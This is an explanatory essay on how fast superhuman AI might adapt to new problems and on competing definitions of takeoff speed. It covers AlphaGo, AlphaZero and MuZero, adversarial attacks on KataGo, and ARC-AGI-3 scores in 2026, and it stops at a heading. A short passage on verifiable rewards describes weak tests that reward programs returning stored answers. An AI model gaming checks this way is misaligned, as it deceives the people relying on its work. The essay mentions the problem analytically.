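# How Fast a Superhuman AI Could Meet New Challenges, and Why Takeoff Speed Is Uncertain

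## What it means to surpass human ability, and what takeoff speed measures

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters treat this as a separate question from "timelines", their word for when AI reaches human level. Two people may both expect human-level AI in 2030 but disagree widely about how capable AI will be in 2031. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early thinking on the subject).

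A narrower question is how long a superhuman system would need to solve a new problem. Suppose a system has learned everything people can show it about battery chemistry, including the textbooks, papers and experts' worked solutions, and experts can no longer find fault with its answers. If it were then given a problem that no chemist has ever solved, it could conceivably need an hour, a month or thirty years. We can't tell which from the fact that it already outperforms every living chemist.

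"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a particular task. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-4, compares computers' advantage over people in multiplication and chess. Computers are better at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor. The best chess program beats the best player nearly every time, but the gap is far smaller, and the program mostly plays openings that people have played for decades.

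### Skill, adaptation speed and rate of improvement

People who ask how good an AI is may mean any of three quantities. Skill is how well a system performs a task after whatever preparation it gets. Adaptation speed is how much time, data and computing it needs to become competent at a task it has not met before. Sample efficiency, which is higher when a learner needs fewer examples, is one part of adaptation speed. The rate of improvement is how much better each new system in a line is than the last, and how soon it arrives. Takeoff speed is about the rate of improvement, while the battery question is mostly about adaptation speed.

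A dedicated chess engine shows how far skill, adaptation speed and rate of improvement can diverge. It beats every living human player at chess but cannot play draughts. Playing more games would not help, because the program has no way to take in new rules, so its programmers would have to write or train another one. A ten-year-old can learn draughts in an afternoon. The engine's skill at chess is therefore superhuman and its adaptation speed is zero, while chess engines in general have improved at a healthy rate for decades because of their programmers' work.

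Language models are a much less extreme case. They can pick up many new tasks from instructions and a few examples, but in the usual design their internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so lasting learning requires more training. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is scornful of most claims about what current methods cannot do, but considers two limits plausible: continual learning (learning on the job) and data efficiency. Both are limits on adaptation. Kokotajlo also wants better measurements of how much a model's performance improves with more time on a task, compared with a person's, because the results could change the forecast a good deal in either direction.

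Some attempts to define advanced AI already separate these attributes. *Levels of AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, proposes measuring performance, generality and autonomy separately. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as expert-level performance at essentially all cognitive tasks, and also requires the ability to acquire new skills.

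Skill and adaptation speed are linked, though. A solver facing a new problem can't rely on experience or other people's solutions, so it has to find a plan and then carry it out. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that weaknesses at these two stages multiply. A plan with twice as many steps, at twice the time per step, takes four times as long. The penalty grows with more layers of planning, and past some level of difficulty the weaker solver never finishes. A modest gain in ability can therefore make an impossible task routine, so it is hard to predict from past performance how long a system will need for the next problem.

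Frequent model releases can also hide how slowly each model adapts. If a developer releases a new model every few months and trains each one on the tasks the previous one failed, users will see AI master new tasks rapidly even though no single model learns fast. But the developer needs material to train on, and people may have none to provide for a problem no one has solved.

### Where human teaching runs out

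People teach a language model through text, demonstrations and ratings. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human writing, and the model scores well by matching what the author wrote. If a whole field shared a mistake, the model scores best by repeating it. A model can still go beyond what any one author knew, because it can combine facts from more writing than any person has read. That may be enough to solve a problem when all the necessary facts are already in print.

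But a system uses up much of this resource before it reaches human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a newly human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, one participant asked why such a system would not have already read most of it on the way to human level. Today's language models support this objection, since their training already includes large amounts of text from the internet.

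Demonstrations are worked examples for the model to imitate. Any departure from an example counts as an error, even an improvement. A model that learns from many demonstrators can perform somewhat better than the typical demonstrator, because their individual mistakes can average out. Problems that nobody has solved have no demonstrations to learn from.

Ratings can train a model beyond what people can do themselves, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Raters compare answers, and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell which answer is better. A mathematician choosing between two 200-page proofs that are both too hard to follow will be swayed by confident prose and familiar-looking steps. Training on such choices teaches the model to be convincing, whether or not it is right.

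Self-play and verifiable rewards can both train a system without a human judge. In self-play, the system improves by playing against copies of itself. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a game was won or a proof is correct. Both methods can keep working above human level, but only where such a check exists.

### Good's argument

A system with no human teachers left might still lead to something better if it could design its own successor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided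 it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes in full.

This argument gives no timescale. Good, a statistician, thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and was wrong. Even if he had been right, we still wouldn't know how long it would take to design the second machine, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Forecasters now call this repeated process of machines designing better machines recursive self-improvement, and the time each round takes is the generation time. Until 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out part of that time, the training needed to put a better algorithm to use. The group added it for its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model.

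The loop can also be very weak at first. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* calculates how far an ordinary useful product falls short of that. Suppose Google makes searching 10 percent faster, and Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a difference to notice. If the company's products did most of the staff's work, the same 10 percent improvement would speed up the company by nearly 10 percent, and the gains would start to compound.

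### Takeoff by the clock

Bostrom measured takeoff as the clock time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers use the same terms with different boundaries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff over months as fast. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls one over months to years slow. A six-month transition is therefore moderate, fast or slow depending on the author, so the labels are of little use without a stated duration. CeSIA also distinguishes speed from continuity, since progress can be extremely rapid but follow a smooth, predictable curve, or be gradual overall but arrive in jumps.

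Measuring takeoff speed requires a start and an end point, but AI that is far above people at some tasks and below them at others may never have a day on which it "reaches human level". Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it, so the takeoff they expect afterwards looks longer than it otherwise would. Forecasters have responded to this vagueness by using narrower milestones.

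A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project defines it more precisely as AI that can do all of a company's AI research and development. It must use only 1 percent of the company's computing to match the "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) that the company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts the time up to SAR as part of timelines, and the time from SAR to superintelligence and beyond as takeoff.

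A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, who introduced the term in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is probably easier to reach, because a TED-AI has to overcome every weakness relative to people, including in vision.

How quickly a TED-AI must be able to adapt depends on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists learning new skills among the tasks at which it must match the best people. Greenblatt now uses the term for an AI that one would strictly prefer to hire over any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to the job. The AI Futures Project's definition gives the system three months to prepare with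 a large technology company's resources, after which it must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. An AI would pass this last test whether it mastered a new profession overnight or in twelve weeks, a difference that could account for most of the time it needs to solve the battery problem.

The endpoint, superintelligence, is more of a stipulation. The AI Futures Project places it twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best person at some task is three standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is nine above it. On a bell curve, about one person in nine quintillion would reach that level. There are no such people to compare a machine with, so the number defines what the forecasters mean but doesn't provide a test for it.

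### Takeoff by its effects

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by growth in world output. By his definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year over those four years, compared with about 3 percent now.

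AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for historical cases of the fast pattern in estimates of world output that reach far back into prehistory. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The only other case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly coincides with the start of agriculture and rests on very sparse data. Even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard, so a fast one would be the first in about five thousand years. That is a reason to want strong evidence before expecting a fast takeoff, but a weak reason to rule one out, because nobody in that time had a machine that could do research.

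Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems already change a great deal before superintelligent ones exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the slow-takeoff view, called this phrasing disingenuous. "Sooner" has to mean sooner relative to superintelligence, and a slow takeoff may well bring everything at a later date.

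Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy defines takeoff as starting much earlier than Bostrom did. In the report, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. Bostrom's takeoff begins at about that endpoint, so a short estimate for one period is little evidence about the length of the other.

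In February 2026, Cotra proposed measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly moves, and then delivers in months, weeks or even days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI must also include the physical side of AI production, so progress accelerates more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks instead expect research to go modestly faster, or expect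 AI only to keep it from slowing down.

This measure doesn't require specifying how intelligent a superintelligence is. But there is no agreed way to count "years of progress" across such different fields, so the measure is more useful for describing disagreements than for settling them.

### Capability and its spread

Imagine a company builds a TED-AI in January and has a superintelligence by September. Outside the company, little changes at first. World output grows by 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, and 20 percent a year for the next four, before doubling within a single year. The AI plans experiments far better than people can, but laboratories and factories take time to build. In the first year, engineers make as much progress as they would have made in three years at the old pace. They make ten years' worth in the third year and fifty years' worth in the seventh.

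An eight-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. Christiano would call this one slow, because output grows 20 percent a year for four years, slightly more than doubling, before it first doubles in a single year. By Cotra's measure, it is also closest to a slow takeoff. The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If AI took thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, Bostrom would call the takeoff slow. But if governments kept AI out of most workplaces for those thirty years and then lifted the restrictions all at once, output might double in one year without first having doubled over four years, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's measure.

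Most of this comes from the gap between having a capability and putting it to use. Sarma and colleagues describe three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then companies build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Bostrom's measure covers the first stage and Christiano's covers the last. Cotra's falls between them, because new technology needs laboratories and factories but not yet a mass of customers.

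How long the gaps will last is disputed. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because software spreads almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and because a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures adoption, and with electricity the long wait came after adoption had begun. A stronger reason to expect shorter delays is that AI might help reorganise the firms that use it, a possibility to which the history of the electric motor offers no guide.

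Some consequences can come before a system spreads through the economy. A system that can find ways into well-defended computer networks is dangerous even while one company holds the only copy, years before economists could detect its effect on output.

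## Game-playing systems that went beyond their human teachers

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. People have played it for thousands of years and have written down much of what they learned. Between 2015 and 2017, the AI company Google DeepMind built a series of Go programs that started from this human record, went on to beat the best living players, and finally played even better without the record. These programs are the clearest evidence that a machine can keep improving after it has learned all it can from people, and DeepMind reported in detail how long the improvement took.

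### Learning without a better player

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the rules of Go but no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance that the player whose turn it is will win. Before training, the network's settings are random, so its outputs are useless.

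Training starts with a search. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Within each one, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that included that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that the network gave a probability of 30 percent starts with a bonus proportional to 0.30, which falls to 0.03 after nine tries. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rated most probable and shifts away from any that turn out badly. The moves it tries most often are usually much better than the network's first guesses, because a capture that is hard to see now may be obvious three moves later.

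The program plays a whole game in this way, choosing the moves for both sides, and the rules determine who won. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of that result, π is the search's move probabilities, and p is the network's. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's settings, θ, so that it doesn't simply memorise its games. Training moves the network's instant guesses about moves closer to the search's probabilities, and its predictions closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better move probabilities for the network to learn from.

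A person could learn similarly by analysing each position for an hour, practising until they could guess the result at a glance, and then building on those guesses in another hour of analysis. The analysis would remain useful however good their guesses became. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero still played much better with search, with an Elo rating of 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it. On the Elo scale, which compares players' strength, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

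These systems depend on a quick and reliable signal of success. A computer can score a finished game of Go almost instantly and without error, and playing another game takes only a little more computing. Self-play also guarantees an equally strong opponent. A program playing itself wins half its games at every level, so it can always learn something from the results, whereas a beginner who played only world champions would lose every game and learn little about which moves were less bad.

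### Code and proofs

Verifiable rewards let developers use the same method to train language models. A developer might have a model write 64 solutions to a programming problem, run them all against a set of tests, and adjust the model to make solutions like the ones that passed more likely. For a theorem, the model writes its proof in a formal language and a proof checker replaces the tests. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* points out that AlphaGo and the newer "reasoning" language models both use reinforcement learning, the general name for training on rewards.

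Training on code and proofs doesn't provide wins as steadily as self-play does, though. In ten thousand attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get about ten successes to learn from, but a model that solves it once in a billion will almost certainly get none. A problem that nobody has solved may well be that hard. Developers can start with easier problems and work up, but they then need problems at every level of difficulty in between.

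The signal can also be wrong. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only lists of up to ten numbers. A program that fails on longer lists will pass, and so will one that returns stored answers instead of sorting. Training on these tests would make both kinds of program more common. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which a person or a model may have translated incorrectly from the original theorem.

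### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The original AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57 percent of the time. They then had the network play earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The resulting network won more than 80 percent of its games against the one trained only on human moves. In October 2015 the complete program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, a result that many had thought was at least a decade away. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

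Human play was still useful to this program in a way its developers hadn't planned. The search worked better when the imitator of human play suggested moves, even though it was a weaker player than the version trained on wins. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while training on wins narrows the choice to one.

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. To test the value of human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of the same network to imitate expert players. The copy was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day, which suggests that human examples helped at first and later limited how well the copy played. AlphaGo Zero also discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and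 later abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. Yet it was slow to learn "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons. Evidently, a system can be advanced in some respects and still lack elementary knowledge.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the parts of the method that were specific to Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two. Both of those programs relied heavily on hand-built knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both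 general and strong. The method was general, but the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so millions of games of chess gave AlphaZero no head start at shogi.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position would follow each simulated move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program whose search worked without the rules. To plan, MuZero learned from experience to predict good next moves, the likely winner, and any points scored along the way. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set new records for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

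MuZero gained much less from searching ahead on Atari than in Go. In Go, its search remained as good as one that used the true rules, even with a hundred times as much thinking time as in training. On Atari, extra search brought small gains that levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned predictions were less accurate. Planning depends on accurate predictions, so it may also help less on messier problems. MuZero also received the score from outside, so it had to learn how each game worked but not what counted as doing well.

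### Fast by the clock, slow by experience

The training times are startling, but the number of games is just as important. A devoted player who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, which is the table's figure for one human lifetime of play.

| Program | Human data | Games against itself | Lifetimes of play | Time to pass an earlier champion | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
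| AlphaGo, 2015 | 30 million positions | At least 30 million | 164 | Not reported | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | None | 4.9 million | 27 | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | None | 29 million | 159 | Not reported | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | 44 million | 241 | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
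| AlphaZero, shogi | None | 24 million | 132 | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | 21 million | 115 | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours because DeepMind ran 5,000 specialised chips at once. A single chip would have needed about five years, and more than two years to pass Stockfish. The famous four hours it took to pass Stockfish therefore reflect DeepMind's hardware at least as much as the program's ability to learn. If the games accumulated evenly over the training run, AlphaZero had played about 19 million of them by then. That is about a hundred human lifetimes' worth, whereas a talented child becomes a grandmaster in a small fraction of one lifetime.

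This comparison is a little unfair, because the child has books and coaches that condense the experience of earlier players, while AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover all of it. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games over thousands of years, and AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games in its three-day run. The program learned far less from each game than a student does, but perhaps at least as much from each game as humanity did.

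Later programs learned more from each game. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor played 30 million training games over several months, about six times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The gain on Atari was larger. MuZero's main version trained on 20 billion frames, which is over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A second version, which went back over its old games with the latest network, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was still about seven times that of the human testers, compared with about twenty times for the main version.

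### How wide is the human range?

AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish at chess in an afternoon, so it can't have spent long at any human level. Some people expect the same of AI in general. They argue that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and an ordinary person, so an AI that improves steadily from the level of a mouse will pass through the whole human range very quickly. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* recounts a change of mind about this argument, which had seemed very convincing until a look at how long computers had actually taken to cross the human range.

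Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human ability, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program played roughly like a beginner, and in 2006 Rybka achieved a higher rating than any person has ever had. The early ratings are uncertain, and the end point is debatable. The span is 40 years if it ends in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, though winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the better player overall.

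*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Some sources give about eight years because they count from 2009, when programs could already give an amateur a decent game. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years. AI Impacts (2020) also found that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy at classifying images to a trained person's.

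So the range of human skill in these games was wide, at least when measured from the bottom, but much narrower near the top. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015, was a professional of modest rank. Fifteen months later, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against the world's strongest professionals. The argument is also right that people are far below the best possible play. By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3,558, while the human record was 2,882, and the programs were still improving.

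Four hours and 49 years can both be correct for chess because they measure different things. The 49 years reflect the rate of improvement as people found better methods and built faster computers. Adaptation speed is how long one finished method needed to master one game, which was four hours. If human-level AI still needs new methods to get much further, the decades are the better guide, although AI would by then be helping to find those methods. The hours are the better guide if existing methods need only more training and a clear signal of success. We can't tell from the history of games which case is closer to the truth for AI research.

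### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

KataGo is a free Go program that learned with much the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned which moves led to wins, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well beyond the level of the best human players. When the researchers let KataGo search ten million positions for each move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

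The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

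KataGo can't learn from such defeats, because its network stays fixed while it plays. It would stay vulnerable to the same trick until someone retrained it. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, began to start 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023 the retrained program could win 50 games out of 50 against the original attacker. But when Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, it won 47 percent of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

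In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Wu's remedy, continued until the end of 2023, produced a program that lost 91 percent of its games to a new kind of attack, which led it to give away two stones for no reason. The researchers also trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing as the defended program, won 81 percent of games against it. The third defence was a new Go program built around a different kind of network, a vision transformer. It lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack.

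The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the defenders searched to different depths. The defences did have some effect. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much. Another attacker, trained with more computing power, still won 42 percent against a far deeper search.

The weakness persisted after a change of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake, because neither side plays toward them. It can be superhuman against nearly everyone and still play very badly in a type of position that rarely came up in training.

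KataGo adapted quickly to attacks that had already been found, in the sense that training it to resist them took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to withstand them. But training against one attack gave KataGo little protection against others. A novice who has seen one ring attack and heard it explained can defend against the variations, and KataGo still couldn't after training on a great many examples.

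### From games to open problems

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the approach behind these programs should now extend to AI in general. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In their view, learning from human data has made language models very versatile, but the next generation of AI agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". Such an agent would learn by acting and observing the results, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it would act in the real world instead of on a Go board.

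The games support part of this. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout its three-day run, whereas it should have stalled at human level if that level were a natural barrier or if progress beyond it required human examples. AlphaZero then surpassed the best existing programs in two more games, and MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules.

KataGo's defeats are a reason for doubt because they suggest that a system can go through a huge amount of experience and still miss something any amateur could point out. This is stronger evidence against self-play than against learning from experience in general. An agent that kept learning after its release would at least encounter its attackers, and Tseng and colleagues propose a similar defender for Go, which updates itself as the attacks change. Such an agent might still have to fail many times before it learned the general lesson,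 which would be tolerable in Go but much less so for an agent running a power station.

The games are a poor guide to speed where each attempt is slow and success is hard to score. Suppose that solving the battery problem that no chemist has solved took a system 4.9 million experiments, as many as the games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. If each experiment took a month and a laboratory could run 10,000 at once, the work would take about 41 years. A system that learned a hundred times as much from each experiment would need about five months. Even then, a month in the laboratory might not reveal whether a battery would still work after fifteen years of use.

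## Tests of how fast AI learns unfamiliar tasks

AlphaZero played about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of chess before it overtook the best existing program, but a system that waits a month for each battery experiment would have to learn from far fewer attempts. Most tests of AI measure how well a system performs after training, however much practice its developer gave it, rather than how many attempts it needs to learn.

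### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. He treated skill as the output of intelligence, so playing superb chess doesn't make a chess engine intelligent. His measure accounts for a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience of the task, and the generalisation difficulty, which is roughly how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised.

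*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reduces the measure to the speed of acquiring a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. With the allowance for difficulty put back in, a simplified version is:

efficiency ≈ (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach a skill of 100, at a difficulty of 1. One needs 40 units of experience and scores 100/(10 + 40), or 2. The other needs 990 units and scores 0.1. A program built with a winning strategy needs no experience, but the strategy counts as prior knowledge, so the program may score no better than the slow learner. Chollet's full version expresses these quantities using algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something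 is the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

One objection to judging AI by how efficiently it learns is that people usually just want the job done. A hospital that needs X-rays read doesn't care whether the system learned from a thousand images or a billion. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) adds that a system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency but still has some intelligence, so the paper separately measures what a system has already learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is sympathetic to Chollet's definition but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

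The objection is right for X-rays, because the examples already exist, but it is weaker for the battery problem, where the system has to produce its own.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles were meant to be too varied to memorise, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects that developers eventually trained their models on huge numbers of similar ones. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta in its reasoning, as the ARC puzzles do, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

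In March 2026 the foundation launched a very different test, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a small video game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, but gets no rules and isn't told what counts as winning. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. In a made-up example, a player might press a key and see a block slide left, notice that the block changes colour when it crosses a striped cell, and only later work out that its colour has to match a pattern in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

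An AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI needed, its score for that level is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 100 percent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason for any length of time between actions without penalty. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much time or computing it uses, which are also part of adaptation speed.

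To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, typically for about seven minutes, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that each game had some people who solved it. Many participants failed, and the baseline for a level is the median among only those who finished it, so a typical participant would score well below 100 percent.

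Models did very poorly at first. *ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.5 percent or less for four leading models at launch. A model that completed only the first of five levels, at human efficiency, would score 6.7 percent on that game, so these models rarely finished even the tutorials. Two successors did no better that spring, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 percent according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

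| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The later scores come from ARC Prize's results table. The best score rose from almost zero to almost the maximum in about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Instead, leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand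 it, to play about as efficiently as people.

Learning unfamiliar games is still expensive for AI systems. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What the jump in scores measures

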